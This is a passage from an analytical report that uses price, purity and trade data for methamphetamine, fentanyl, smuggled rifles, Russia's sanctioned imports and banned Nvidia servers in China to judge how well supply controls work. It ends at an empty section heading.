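Seizures can also grow while prices fall. The Spinoff's *The price of meth has been plunging in NZ* (2026) reports that methamphetamine in New Zealand became almost 50% cheaper over seven years, while the authorities made record seizures. The drug remained highly potent, so dilution does not explain the fall.

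### A shock that lasted a few months

Supply disruptions sometimes show up clearly in prices. In mid-1995 the US government cut off supplies of the chemicals used to make methamphetamine. Dobkin and Nicosia (2009), in *The War on Drugs*, found that the drug's price tripled and its purity fell from 90% to 20%. Amphetamine-related hospital admissions halved, admissions for treatment fell by 35%, and use among people under arrest fell by 55%. Property and violent crime did not fall substantially.

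This case is persuasive because the change was far larger than the usual noise and also appeared in hospital and clinic data, which did not depend on police purchases. The disruption was also brief. The price returned to its earlier level within four months, while purity and hospital admissions took about eighteen months to get close to theirs. Anyone who followed only the price would have concluded that the disruption was over while users were still getting a much weaker drug.

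Later restrictions on the same kind of chemicals had smaller effects. *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?* (Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg, 2013) estimates that state rules on over-the-counter medicines reduced the number of methamphetamine laboratories by 36%. Cunningham, Finlay and Stoecker studied a stricter law that required a prescription for these medicines and found no evidence that it affected the price of methamphetamine. They think such laws can close small local laboratories while production moves out of state. Counting closed laboratories would therefore have made the policy look more effective than the price did.

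### The fentanyl dispute

A larger and more recent case, the fall in US deaths from synthetic opioids, is still in dispute. These deaths, mainly from fentanyl, reached 76,000 in 2023, and by the end of 2024 the death rate had fallen by more than a third. In January 2026 Kasey Vangelov and colleagues, including Caulkins and Reuter, argued in *Science* that a supply shock was probably the main cause of the fall, and that Chinese action against chemical suppliers had probably set off the shock.

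*Sudden drop in fentanyl overdose deaths linked to Biden-era global supply shock* (Petrova, 2026) describes the evidence for this link. The average purity of fentanyl powder tested by the DEA fell from about 25% in 2023 to about 11% at the end of 2024. The number of fentanyl seizures fell by 37% between the first half of 2023 and the second half of 2024. Reddit users began to complain of a "drought" in July 2023. Deaths also fell in Canada, where traffickers make their own fentanyl but also depend on Chinese chemicals, which suggests a cause further up the supply chain than Mexico.

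Drug dealers who run short often dilute the drug instead of raising the price. In *Fentanyl pipeline snapped*, Reuter notes that fentanyl prices had not fallen, as they probably would have if demand had dropped. If the price per gram stayed level while purity fell from 25% to 11%, the price per pure gram more than doubled, as in the example of the $20 bag.

That calculation depends on the 25%, which Dasgupta, Sibley and colleagues (2026) question in *Fentanyl purity and overdose decline*. In 2023 and 2024 the DEA temporarily told its laboratories to concentrate on seizures of 800 grams or more, which tend to be purer than street drugs. Some of the rise to 25%, and of the later fall, may therefore come from a change in what the laboratories tested. The size of the fall depends heavily on whether it is measured from that peak. Powder purity was 10.3% in 2025, according to DEA averages cited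 in Filter's *Fentanyl Pill Purity Has Dropped by Nearly Half Since 2024*. That is 60% below the peak in the DEA's monthly chart but only about 20% below the chart's figure for July 2022, before the rise. The comparison is rough because the averages and the chart do not match exactly.

Dasgupta and colleagues also checked whether purity and deaths moved together before the decline. Between July 2022 and September 2023 the DEA's purity figure rose from 12.8% to 25.8%. Over the same months the fentanyl death rate fell by 45% in the Midwest, 20% in the Northeast and 15% in the South, and rose by 9% in the West. In the following year purity fell by more than half and deaths fell by 44% to 49% in every region. Many things were falling in those years, however, so a correlation with deaths is weak evidence of a cause. Deaths were more strongly correlated with consumer sentiment, an implausible cause,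 than Vangelov and colleagues had found them to be with purity.

Petrova links the Chinese measures to the meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi in November 2023, but deaths had started to fall in the middle of that year, so Chinese action after the summit could have prolonged the decline but not started it.

There was probably a shortage of some kind. The complaints on Reddit do not depend on DEA sampling, and according to Petrova, pills became weaker as well as powder. The size of the shortage and how much it contributed to the fall in deaths are much less certain. Pacula, Caulkins and Reuter agreed about STRIDE in 2008, but Pacula is now among the critics of the paper that Caulkins and Reuter helped to write. They are also arguing over very limited data. Dasgupta and colleagues had to read the monthly purity figures off a chart in a DEA report. Midgette and Reuter (2024) complain that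 the federal government makes little effort to collect systematic data on drug markets, and they want it to give researchers access to STRIDE again.

### The quality of a smuggled chip

For chips, the counterpart of the price per pure gram is the price per unit of usable computing power. Dividing a price by the number of H100-equivalents is only a first step, because servers with the same H100-equivalent count can differ greatly in what a buyer can do with them, and dealers' quotes often leave out the details that affect this.

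| Attribute | What to record with the price | Likely error if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Exact version, memory, number of chips | The average price moves when the mix of models changes |
| Condition | New, used, repaired or modified | Repaired goods pass for cheap new ones, so the premium looks too low |
| Warranty | Who replaces a failed chip, and for how long | The price leaves out the buyer's later costs |
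| Interconnect | Links between the chips, and network equipment between servers | Loose cards look as useful for training as a complete server |
| Matched quantity | Number of identical servers one seller can deliver, and when | Prices of small lots stand in for the price of a cluster |

Crack and powder cocaine show the risk of combining prices for different chip models. They contain the same drug, but the National Research Council found that crack cost 85% more than powder in Boston in 1995, while powder cost 70% more than crack in Washington in 1989. Between 1991 and 1992 their prices in Washington moved in opposite directions. The prices of H200 and B300 servers could diverge in the same way, for instance if China let in more H200s while the United States kept its ban on B300s, and a single average for "Nvidia servers" would hide the difference.

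Chip buyers can check a chip's model and memory with ordinary software and measure its speed in a short test, so they know more about what they are buying than drug buyers do. But they can't easily find out how long a repaired board will last, so for condition and warranty they pay for the quality they expect, as drug buyers do. Gamers Nexus met repairers who add memory to cards, which makes quality harder to judge because a modified card may be worth more than Nvidia's original.

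Suppose an eight-chip H100 server sells for $300,000 with a warranty where it is legal and for $330,000 without one in China. The quoted premium is 1.10. If the Chinese buyer also expects to spend $30,000 on repairs and to lose a tenth of the server's working life to breakdowns, the total is $360,000 for the equivalent of 7.2 working chips, or $50,000 each. The legal buyer pays $37,500 each, assuming no breakdowns, so the quality-adjusted premium is 1.33. In a shortage, dealers could also do what fentanyl dealers apparently did and hold the price steady while selling worse goods, such as repaired boards in place of new ones. The quoted premium would then not reflect the shortage at all.

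The value of the interconnect depends on the buyer's purpose. Eight separate cards are a poor substitute for a linked server if a company is training a large model, but a company running a small finished model on a single card may not need the link. The same pair of prices can therefore give one quality-adjusted premium for training and another for running models.

Drugs cost less per gram in large purchases. Smuggled chips could cost more per unit in large orders, because a hundred identical servers from one seller are worth more to a developer than a hundred assorted ones from twenty sellers. Most published quotes are for small lots, so using them to estimate what a large developer pays would repeat the mistake that Arkes and colleagues found in Horowitz's test, which used a one-gram price for an agency whose median purchase was 21 grams.

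## Prices of weapons and other embargoed goods

Chips and guns, unlike drugs, stay in use for years. Research on illegal weapons is therefore a better guide than research on drugs to what happens when a government restricts a product its target already owns in large numbers.

### Old stock and new supply

The number of usable rifles or chips in a country changes from one year to the next according to

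S(this year) = (1 − d) × S(last year) + N

where N is the number that arrive during the year and d is the share of the old stock that breaks or becomes obsolete. If N stays constant, the stock settles at N/d. The Small Arms Survey's *What Price the Kalashnikov?* (2007), published by a research group in Geneva, assumes that d is 5% for Kalashnikov rifles, which can last up to 50 years. At that rate a country holds as many rifles as arrive in twenty years, so an embargo that halves arrivals takes a long time to make much difference. The table compares this with drugs, and with an invented rate of 25% for chips.

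| Product | Stock lost per year | Fall in stock 1 year after arrivals halve | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs | 100% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Chips | 25% | 13% | 29% | 38% |
| Rifles | 5% | 3% | 7% | 11% |

The effect on chips in China would probably come faster than the table suggests. China's stock has been growing, so recent arrivals make up a larger share of it than they would if the stock were constant.

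Prices depend on how much of the existing stock is for sale, which can change without any change in imports. In Iraq, according to the Small Arms Survey, a Kalashnikov cost $80 to $150 before the 2003 invasion and $50 to $80 just after it, because traders had seized the defeated army's stockpiles. By 2006 the price had risen to $400 to $800, because Iraqis wanted rifles for security, crime and war, and foreign troops hindered supply from neighbouring countries.

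*Channels of small-arms proliferation* (Markowski et al., 2008) lists ways that legal weapons leak into the illegal stock, including raids on armouries, bribed guards and capture in battle. After Libya's government fell in 2011, looters took hundreds and perhaps thousands of portable anti-aircraft missiles, and *Weapons Compass* (Florquin, Lipott and Wairagu, 2019) reports that some turned up in Mali, Tunisia and Lebanon. China also has a legal stock of chips, which includes the H20s that companies imported before April 2025. If their owners sold them, the H20s would compete with smuggled chips and might lower the price of smuggled chips too. An analyst could mistake that fall in price for a sign that smuggling had become easier.

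### Kalashnikov prices in 115 countries

The economist Phillip Killicoat made the first attempt to compare gun prices around the world in *Weaponomics* (2007), a World Bank working paper, and in the Small Arms Survey's study of the same year. He collected prices that private buyers paid or dealers quoted for Kalashnikovs between 1986 and 2005. His 326 observations, each covering one country in one five-year period, ranged from $12 in Angola to $6,000 in Japan and averaged $471.

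Killicoat then tested which features of a country were associated with high rifle prices. The clearest was effective government. Prices were $136 to $216 higher for each extra point on a World Bank scale, on which countries in his data scored between −2.3 and 2.4. Rifles were cheaper in Africa, which he attributed to porous borders, and in countries whose neighbours spent heavily on their armies. Prices were also lower in countries that had fought a bloody civil war and so presumably had a large stock of old weapons. This effect was small, about $55 for a typical difference between countries.

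On the demand side, Killicoat found weak statistical evidence that rifles cost somewhat more in richer countries. None of his measures of people's motivation to buy a rifle, including the outbreak of a civil war, had a detectable effect on price. He thought his measures were poor and that wars might bring in sellers as well as buyers, so he did not conclude that motivation was unimportant. He also had no data on how many rifles people bought, so he could not estimate separate supply and demand curves. Together, his variables explained less than a fifth of the variation in prices. The link between effective government and high prices fits *Risks and Prices* better than most of the drug evidence does, but it comes from comparing countries that differ in many other ways, so it is weak evidence of what would happen if one country tightened enforcement.

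The prices are also doubtful. More than half came from an archive of documents on the illegal arms trade, and Killicoat drew on many journalists' accounts. He acknowledged that reporters may exaggerate or pick out extreme prices. In the 22 cases where he had more than one price for the same country and period, they differed by less than 30% on average. This agreement is reassuring only if the sources were independent, and two reporters who visit the same market may well be told the same price. He also could not record whether a sale was legal, or whether the buyer was an individual or an armed group. Reports of chip prices in China often omit the same details.

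### Lebanese prices and the Syrian war

To get better data for *Price Watch* (2013), by Nicolas Florquin, the Small Arms Survey had local researchers ask at least two dealers a month for prices in Lebanon, Pakistan and Somalia between February 2011 and September 2012. They found that "Kalashnikov" was too broad a category. In Pakistan in September 2012, a second-hand Russian rifle cost about $760, a new one almost $1,900 and a local copy $140. The two main informants in Mogadishu sometimes contradicted each other, so Florquin used only the one who seemed more reliable.

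Lebanon's prices were the most informative because war broke out in neighboring Syria. Syrians crossed the border to buy weapons, and the price of an ordinary Kalashnikov rose from $975 in February 2011 to $1,900 a year later. Across all the weapons in the survey, prices had a correlation of 0.81 with monthly deaths in Syria, and ammunition prices had a correlation of 0.93. Prices and deaths both mostly rose throughout, so the correlation alone is weak evidence that the fighting raised prices, as it was for fentanyl purity and deaths. But the death toll is a measure of demand that does not come from arms dealers, and the dealers also named the fighting as a reason for the increases.

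Lebanese enforcement tightened at the same time, and dealers also blamed the price increase on border controls, police action against sellers and the navy's seizure of a ship carrying weapons. Someone who knew only about these measures could have attributed the whole increase to them. In Pakistan, where fighting had started long before the survey, Florquin found no correlation between prices and violence. He suggests that data going back to 2001 might have given a different result.

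Price drops can also be hard to interpret. By mid-2012 the price of an ordinary Kalashnikov had fallen by 24%. The journalist Nicholas Blanford thought a fall at about this time supported reports that Syrian rebels were getting more weapons. But over the same months the price of the M16 rifle rose by 20% and that of the PKM machine gun by 42%, and Florquin's informants said the rebels had begun to want more sophisticated arms. If they were right, demand had moved to other models, and the cheaper Kalashnikov did not show that weapons in general had become easier to get.

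### What investors seemed to know

Dealers choose what to tell researchers, but neither they nor smugglers control the share prices of arms makers. *Detecting Illegal Arms Trade* (DellaVigna and La Ferrara, 2009) looked for evidence of embargo breaking in those prices. It assumes that some investors know which companies break embargoes, even if the public doesn't. If fighting flares up in a country under embargo, shares in a company that secretly sells arms there should rise, while shares in a company that obeys the embargo should fall because the fighting delays the return of lawful sales.

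They picked 18 sudden events, such as coups and ceasefires, in eight countries under UN arms embargoes, and followed 153 arms makers listed on stock markets. For each company they calculated the abnormal return, the part of the change in its share price that general market movements do not explain:

abnormal return = r − (a + b × m)

Here r is the change in the share price and m is the change in the company's national stock market. The constants a and b, estimated from the previous year's data, describe how the share normally moves with that market. If a is 0 and b is 1.2, a share that rises 2% on a day when the market rises 1% has an abnormal return of 0.8%.

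Over the three days around an event that worsened a conflict during an arms embargo, weapons companies based in countries with little corruption lost about 0.4%, while those in more corrupt countries gained about 0.7%. The pattern held in 13 or 14 of the 18 events, depending on the group. DellaVigna and La Ferrara repeated the analysis with returns from 396 other days before and after the events, and only once found a gap between the groups as large as the real one. Conflict events outside embargoes produced no difference between the groups, which counts against the idea that companies in corrupt countries just make weapons better suited to poor countries' wars.

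The losses are more relevant to measuring how effective the embargoes were. If the embargoes had no effect, companies in less corrupt countries would have had no lawful sales to lose. DellaVigna and La Ferrara conclude that the embargoes were at least partly effective, although other companies were probably breaking them.

The method assumes that investors are well informed, and it can't distinguish companies that broke the embargo themselves from those that sold to someone who did. It is also much better at describing groups than at identifying culprits. UN investigators named mostly brokers and none of the 153 companies. DellaVigna and La Ferrara take this as a sign that larger companies are harder to catch, and perhaps that governments are less keen to catch them.

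Analysts could try the same with the share prices of listed server makers and distributors when the United States suddenly tightens or relaxes enforcement. It would probably not work for Nvidia, whose lawful sales are large enough to hide any effect of smuggling. Small distributors are more promising, since the arms effect was strongest among the smallest quarter of companies. But news about enforcement also affects their lawful business, so a fall in share price alone would not show that a company depended on smuggled sales.

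Import records are another source that dealers don't control. In *Arms imports in the wake of embargoes*, Bove and Böhmelt (2021) found that arms imports rise in the neighbours of embargoed states, which suggests that suppliers move weapons across the border into those states. Imports may also rise because the neighbours are arming themselves against the war next door.

### What Russia pays for controlled goods

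After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the United States, the European Union and their allies restricted exports to Russia of 50 types of goods that its arms industry needs, including microchips, bearings and machine tools. China did not join them. Russia no longer publishes detailed trade figures, but its trading partners do, so researchers can calculate a rough price, called a unit value, by dividing the value of each shipment by its weight or the number of items.

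In *From sanctions to price surges*, Korhonen and Simola (2025) of the Bank of Finland's Institute for Emerging Economies (BOFIT) found that the prices Russia paid for sanctioned goods rose sharply even when the seller's country had imposed no sanctions. They take this as strong evidence that sanctions limited Russia's access to the goods. The Moscow Times' *China Hikes Prices on Dual-Use Goods Exports to Russia* (2025) and Ukrinform's *China raises prices on military-related exports to Russia due to sanctions* give BOFIT's main figures. The newest estimates are in *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* by Risinger and Hilgenstock (2026) of the KSE Institute, a think tank at the Kyiv School of Economics. They compare the prices Russia pays with those China's other customers pay and with world prices.

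| Source | Goods | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Moscow Times (BOFIT) | Controlled goods from China, 2021–2024 | Similar Chinese goods sold elsewhere | Prices up 87%, against 9% |
| Ukrinform (BOFIT) | Sanctioned goods from Turkey | Turkey's other exports | Prices up 25–55% more |
| Risinger and Hilgenstock | Controlled goods from China, 2025 | What China's other customers pay | Markup of about 300% |
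| Risinger and Hilgenstock | Controlled goods from all suppliers, most of the war | World prices | Markup below 50% |

A markup of 300% means Russia pays four times as much, which would be a premium of 4 in the terms used here for chips. The two KSE figures differ so much because they use different benchmarks. If a Chinese part costs $1 in India and $4 in Russia, and the world average for that kind of part is $3, the markup is 300% over the Indian price and 33% over the world average. Russia also pays its other suppliers little more than the world price for some of the most valuable goods, and less than the world price for others.

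Risinger and Hilgenstock warn that the results depend heavily on method, and they make no claim about cause. Russia already paid China more than other buyers did in 2021, possibly because it wanted better products, so the controls did not cause the whole markup. Unit values, like average server prices, also change when buyers switch products, and Chupilkin, Javorcik and colleagues found in *Decision to leave* (2024) that the mix of Russia's imports changed substantially after the sanctions.

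Where prices did rise, the extra money seems to have gone mostly to sellers. *Working Around Sanctions. What Cost to Russia?* (2025), from the French research centre CEPII, attributes the general rise in Russia's import prices mainly to higher profit margins and finds that the cost of getting round sanctions does not explain it. Chinese exporters with few competitors can charge more because supply is scarce, without taking much risk.

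Analysts need to compare the markup with the quantity traded to judge how much export controls restrict supply. Chinese exports of ball bearings to Russia were worth 76% more in 2024 than in 2021, but their volume was 13% lower, according to Ukrinform, so the unit value roughly doubled (1.76 / 0.87). An analyst who looked only at the total value would have wrongly concluded that China had more than replaced Russia's lost supplies of bearings.

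Risinger and Hilgenstock find that the value of Russia's imports of the controlled goods fell by more than half for an extended period and has not returned to its pre-war level. If prices rose by 30% on average, half the earlier spending would buy about 38% of the earlier quantity. The shortfall is probably larger still relative to what Russia would have imported without the controls, because the war greatly increased its arms industry's needs. But part of the early fall may have been harmless to Russia, because its companies could use up stocks they had built before the war. According to the analysis site Re: Russia, the country's imports of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, rose from an average of $2.2 billion a month in most of 2021 to $2.9 billion in January 2022.

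Russia has spent more on importing computer-controlled machine tools since 2022, and in 2025 it paid China nearly 300% more for them than other customers did. Before the war, it bought most of its machine tools from the countries that now restrict their export to Russia, which include the world's leading makers. The controls have therefore probably made Russia pay much more and perhaps accept lower quality. It is unclear whether fewer machines arrived, because higher prices could account for the extra spending, as they did for ball bearings.

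Prices may also not rise when enforcement reduces trade. In December 2023 the US government threatened foreign banks with sanctions if they helped to finance Russia's arms industry, and Risinger and Hilgenstock found no immediate rise in the Chinese markup. Yet *The Effectiveness of EU Export Bans on Military Goods* (Scheckenhofer, Teti and colleagues, 2026) estimates that tougher enforcement and pressure on intermediary countries in early 2024 cut exports to 8% of their pre-war level. Until then, the EU's bans had raised the cost of trade by only 19%. The two studies cover different goods, so they are only loosely comparable.

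### Tracing recovered weapons

Conflict Armament Research, a British organisation, sends teams to war zones to photograph captured weapons and record their serial numbers, then asks manufacturers and governments who bought each one. A successful trace shows the last lawful owner, and so roughly where the weapon left legal trade. The date of manufacture helps to separate new leaks from old stock, because a rifle made two years ago must have left legal trade since then.

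According to Re: Russia, American companies made over 70% of the foreign components that investigators found in Russian weapons, and European companies made over 20%. Russia therefore still uses Western parts, but investigators cannot tell from a manufacturer's name who sold a part to Russia or when. Some parts may have come from stocks that Russia bought before 2022, and others through intermediaries. Risinger and Hilgenstock found that direct exports from the countries that impose the controls have almost disappeared, while Hong Kong has taken over much of the trade in some kinds of microchip.

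Recovered items are not a random sample either. Suppose smugglers send 1,000 parts through one network and 100 through another. If investigators recover 0.5% of the first group and 10% of the second, they will have five parts from the large network and ten from the small one, so the small network will look twice as important. Recovery rates can differ this much because investigators reach only some battlefields and some weapons leave more behind than others. Traces also fail when someone has removed the serial number or a manufacturer does not reply.

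Markings can even be false. Global Initiative (2022), a network that studies organised crime, found rifles in Somalia that had been altered to look Russian. Buyers there paid about $1,450 for either a Russian or a Chinese rifle, although the Russian ones tended to be decades older.

A trace is most reliable for proving that a particular route existed. It is much less useful for estimating how many goods used that route, because nobody knows what share of them investigators recovered. Smuggled chips are even harder to sample than weapons, because weapons end up on battlefields, where an opponent can collect them, while a server in a Chinese data centre normally stays with its owner until it wears out.

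## Prices of banned Nvidia servers in China

Outsiders can rarely count the servers in Chinese data centres, but journalists can ask dealers in Shenzhen for prices, and their reports now cover more than three years. In 2024, one type of banned chip cost less to rent in China than in the United States. By late 2026, dealers were asking several times the US price for a new server. The exact multiple depends on which US price an analyst uses and whether buyers pay the asking price.

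### Reported prices since 2023

The earliest quotes are for the A100 in 2023, when two vendors in a Shenzhen electronics market offered Reuters reporters small numbers of the cards at $20,000 each, double the usual price, according to the hardware site TechPowerUp. In 2024 the Financial Times found that Chinese data centres charged $6 an hour for a server with eight A100s, against about $10 in the United States, according to GZERO Media's *When banned US chips are cheaper in China*. The high purchase price and the low rent can both be true if China already had plenty of A100s, including those that companies bought before the controls began. The low rent is a poor guide to how scarce newer models were.

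Notebookcheck, summarising another Financial Times investigation, reported that more than $1 billion worth of the newer B200 processors reached China in mid-2025, within three months of the US tightening its rules. It also reported that a reseller in Anhui province sold racks of them at a 50% markup, the same figure DigiTimes reported.

Nvidia and its partners began shipping the B300 in September 2025, and most price reports since then concern servers with eight of these chips. Pan, Mo and Chen (2026), in *Prices of Nvidia’s B300 server at $1 million in China*, first reported the million-dollar price for Reuters on 30 April. The Hong Kong newspaper The Standard carries the same story with more of its figures. For June, OODA Loop summarises Financial Times interviews, and James (2026), in *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown*, gives a price for A100 servers.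 The autumn quotes come from *倒卖B300*, an investigation by the Chinese business magazine Caijing (财经杂志). The November quotes come from Ferreira and from Downing (2026), in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*. 方 gives the South China Morning Post's figure for early December.

| Date | Product | Price in China | US price in the same report | Premium | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
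| 2023 | A100 card | $20,000 | About $10,000 | 2.0 | TechPowerUp |
| 2024 | Rent of an eight-A100 server | $6 an hour | About $10 an hour | 0.6 | GZERO Media |
| Mid-2025 | B200 rack | 50% above US price | Not given | 1.5 | Notebookcheck |
| Late 2025 | B300 server | 4 million yuan | $500,000 | 1.2 | The Standard |
| April 2026 | B300 server | 7 million yuan | $550,000 | 1.9 | The Standard |
| April 2026 | Rent of a B300 server, one-year contract | Up to 190,000 yuan a month | Not given | – | The Standard |
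| June 2026 | B300 server | Over 8 million yuan | $400,000 | 2.9 | OODA Loop |
| June 2026 | RTX 6000 Pro workstation card | Up to 130,000 yuan (50,000 in January) | Not given | – | OODA Loop |
| June 2026 | A100 server | Up to $82,000, triple the earlier price | Not given | – | James |
| September 2026 | B300 server | Over 15 million yuan | $550,000 | 4.0 | 财经杂志 |
| 10 October 2026 | B300 server | Over 17 million yuan | $550,000 | 4.5 | 财经杂志 |
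| 9 November 2026 | B300 "rack", probably one server | $2.8 million | Not given | – | Downing |
| 26 November 2026 | B300 server | Up to $3.4 million | Not given | 5 to 6 | Ferreira |
| 3 December 2026 | B300 server | $3 million | Not given | – | 方 |

The premiums assume 6.8 yuan to the dollar. Several entries are the top of a range. For example, 财经杂志 gives 5.5 to 7 million yuan for April, so the Reuters figure may describe the more expensive end of the market. The apparent fall from $3.4 million to $3 million within a week probably doesn't reflect a real drop in prices, because the first figure is a maximum and the second is a single quote.

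### The US price in the denominator

The premium in the table rises from 1.9 in April to 2.9 in June, mostly because the two figures use different US prices. The Chinese price rose only from 7 to 8 million yuan, and with a US price of $550,000 in both months, the premium would have gone from 1.9 to 2.1. The Financial Times priced the DGX B300, Nvidia's own version of the server, while Reuters gave a price for B300 servers in general, and the two may differ in memory and network equipment.

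The late 2025 premium is just as sensitive to the baseline price. Thubron's *Nvidia's banned AI servers are selling for $1.1 million* converts 4 million yuan to $589,000 and calls that price inflated. It is about 1.5 times a baseline of $400,000, but only 1.2 times the $500,000 that Reuters' sources gave, a premium low enough for a smuggler's ordinary costs to explain.

The choice mattered much more by November, because US prices had probably risen since the spring and no report gives a newer figure. Rents allow a rough update. According to The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* (2026), an index kept by Liquid Compute, a New York startup, showed the rent of one B300 chip rising 58%, from $4.55 an hour in November 2025 to $7.19 on 24 November 2026. If server prices had also risen 58% from $500,000, a B300 server would have cost about $790,000.

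| US price of a B300 server | Where the figure comes from | Premium if the Chinese price is $3 million | Premium if it is $3.4 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| $400,000 | Financial Times, June 2026 | 7.5 | 8.5 |
| $550,000 | Reuters, April 2026 | 5.5 | 6.2 |
| $790,000 | Reuters' late 2025 price, raised in line with rents | 3.8 | 4.3 |

Ferreira's estimate of "5x to 6x" for a $3.4 million server implies a US price of roughly $570,000 to $680,000, which falls between the second and third rows of the table. The premium would drop to 2.5 only if the US price had reached $1.2 million.

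List prices have probably risen less than rents, but a buyer who orders at the list price has to wait. Stan (2026), in *B300 rental prices fall as Asia’s data centres look for US buyers*, cites a Taiwanese newspaper's estimate that new B300 orders take 26 to 40 weeks. A Chinese company that pays $3 million for a server it can collect this week is getting it sooner than an American company could at the list price. The $3 million should therefore be compared with what an American company would pay for immediate delivery, which is presumably well above $550,000.

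Tax may also inflate the ratio. The one sales contract that 财经杂志 describes includes Chinese tax, and a company that imported a server legally would also pay the 13% value-added tax on ordinary imports. If the $3 million quote includes this tax, it should be compared with $621,500 instead of $550,000, which lowers the ratio from 5.5 to 4.8.

Even with the US price at $790,000, the premium roughly tripled in a year, from 1.2 to 3.8. The rise is therefore much better established than the premium's level on any one date, as with drug prices.

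### What dealers ask and what buyers pay

Almost all the prices in the table are asking prices. 财经杂志 followed several people who tried to turn such quotes into sales. Zhou Zijie, a professional middleman who had traded in face-mask material during the pandemic, spent two months looking for B300 servers in Shenzhen without completing a deal. He went to a hotel where he had been told an owner of B300s was staying, and found forty or fifty people waiting, all of them middlemen. Another seller would sell him one server only if he also ordered eight for later delivery. Prospective buyers were also unreliable, and one sent him forged bank records. Restaurant owners, gold dealers and bitcoin miners had all entered the trade.

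The large number of brokers helps to explain why reports on availability conflict. Ferreira describes finding restricted chips in Shenzhen as "simply a matter of asking the right person", and a vendor there told a reporter that he also sold to Russians and Iranians, according to Stan (2026), in *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale*. Yet resellers in the same city told the South China Morning Post a week later that the B300 had long been out of stock. If forty brokers offer the same server, a visitor will hear forty offers and may reasonably conclude that supply is plentiful. Physical sightings are rarer, but a second middleman, Zhang Yilin, toured three warehouses in Hong Kong in September and counted at least four B300 servers, eight H100 servers and about a dozen H200 servers.

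Prices in contracts for later delivery are a better guide to what buyers pay than spot prices, and they are much lower. Li Ling, whose company buys servers for Chinese clients, quoted $1.35 million in early August for a B300 server that would arrive in 8 to 12 weeks. On 8 September Li showed 财经杂志 a contract for 10.3 million yuan, tax included, with delivery in 4 to 8 weeks. That month dealers were asking over 15 million yuan for a server for immediate delivery. The contract price is 2.8 times the US price of $550,000, and the spot price is 4.0 times.

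A discount of nearly a third for waiting a month or two is suspicious. Under the contract, a seller who resold the server to someone else would have to refund the buyer and pay 30% of the price on top. A buyer who trusted that clause would expect either a server worth 15 million yuan for 10.3 million, or a refund plus 3.1 million in compensation. Demand from such buyers should have pushed the contract price close to the spot price.

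One explanation is that buyers did not trust the clause. 财经杂志 notes that courts are unlikely to enforce such contracts, given where the goods come from. Zhou claimed that servers were available on the spot because sellers had broken earlier promises. A seller who had agreed to deliver at 7 million yuan and could now get 13 million would still be 3.9 million better off after paying a penalty of 2.1 million. The other explanation is that few people paid 15 million. Both are probably partly right, in which case the price of a server that a buyer could count on receiving was somewhere between the two figures.

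There is even less evidence about large buyers. Li said that better-connected suppliers sell at least 128 servers at a time, which would cost around $190 million at the September contract price. No report gives a price for an order of that size. According to The Standard, many Chinese technology companies also avoid owning Nvidia hardware directly because they fear US sanctions. They rent it instead. An investor who helped to build a data centre in Guizhou province last year told 财经杂志 that its H100, H200 and B300 machines were all on lease to one large internet company and running at full capacity. Companies like that one bear the cost of the controls through the rents they pay.

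Renting a B300 server in China cost 190,000 yuan a month in April, or about $4.80 per chip per hour. Liquid Compute's index rose from $4.55 in November 2025 to $7.72 by the end of October 2026, so its April value was presumably in between. A company in China could therefore rent a B300 for about the same as elsewhere, or less, while buying one cost nearly twice the US price. The comparison is imperfect because a one-year lease usually costs less per hour than short-term use, and the index may mix the two.

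At those rates, the buyer of a 7-million-yuan server would need 37 months of rent to recover the price, before running costs. A US buyer who paid $550,000 and earned even the November 2025 rate would need 21 months. Buyers in China probably accepted the slower return because they expected rents or resale values to rise. By September, dealers were asking more than double the April price, so the buyers were right, at least on paper. Part of the April premium therefore reflected expected scarcity, and the premium overstated how scarce computing power already was.

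### Why prices rose in 2026

Rising world prices explain a small part of the increase. The US price of a B300 server rose by 10% between late 2025 and April 2026. The same rise in China would have taken the price from 4 million to 4.4 million yuan, but it reached 7 million. If US prices rose in line with rents over the whole year to December, a matching rise would have taken the Chinese price to about 6.3 million yuan, but dealers were asking the equivalent of 20 million.

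Traders mostly attribute the price rises to American enforcement. Reuters' sources said prices had been climbing since the start of the year but rose sharply once the grey market came under pressure, and they linked the shortage to the March charges against Supermicro's co-founder. Traders who spoke to the Financial Times put the start earlier, with US investigations at the end of 2025, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *In China, Nvidia chips are selling at record prices*. One said "the loopholes have narrowed". The timing fits a squeeze on supply in the spring, though dealers also have an interest in telling customers that goods are becoming scarce.

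Enforcement explains prices in the rest of the year less well. Quotes rose by about 14% between April and June and then nearly doubled between June and September. Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people in a server case in late August, which may have contributed, but no event in those months was as prominent as the March charges. The amateur speculators described by 财经杂志 also arrived that summer, and some of the increase may come from brokers quoting to other brokers.

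Beijing's import curbs affected B300 prices indirectly. By April the US and Chinese governments had both approved H200 exports, but none had shipped because the two sides disagreed over the conditions. The Standard lists this uncertainty among the causes of the rise in B300 prices. Companies that had hoped to buy H200s legally were competing for smuggled servers instead.

The H200 offers a rough comparison, since Washington licensed it in 2026 but kept its ban on the B300. Asking prices for H200 servers roughly tripled in the year to October, while those for B300 servers rose a little more than fourfold from late 2025. The difference between these increases understates the effect of the American ban, because buyers who can't find a B300 bid for an H200 and push up its price too. The H200 was also not freely available, because Beijing was holding it back.

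Demand for Chinese AI models grew. Morgan Stanley estimated that their share of worldwide use of tokens, the units of text that AI models process, rose from 5% in March 2025 to 32% a year later. MiniMax, Zhipu and Alibaba's Qwen each reported that usage in February and March was as much as six or seven times its December level. Demand for smuggled servers may not have grown nearly as fast, because companies can run models more efficiently, use Chinese chips or rent capacity abroad.

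Prices rose across several products, which also points to demand. By June the B300 had doubled in price, the RTX 6000 Pro had risen 2.6-fold and servers with the five-year-old A100 had tripled. Arrests on the smuggling routes raise the cost of bringing in a B300, but they don't reduce the supply of A100s already in Chinese data centres. Those became more expensive because more people wanted them, including buyers who had given up on newer servers. James found that buyers were also turning to gaming cards.

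Demand alone would not have raised the premium so far if smugglers had been able to bring in more servers at the old cost. The premium of 1.2 in late 2025 suggests that they could do so then. They apparently no longer could by the spring, which is the best evidence in these prices that some barrier had tightened or that the trade had reached its capacity. The barrier may have been American, Chinese or both.

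### Did fewer servers arrive?

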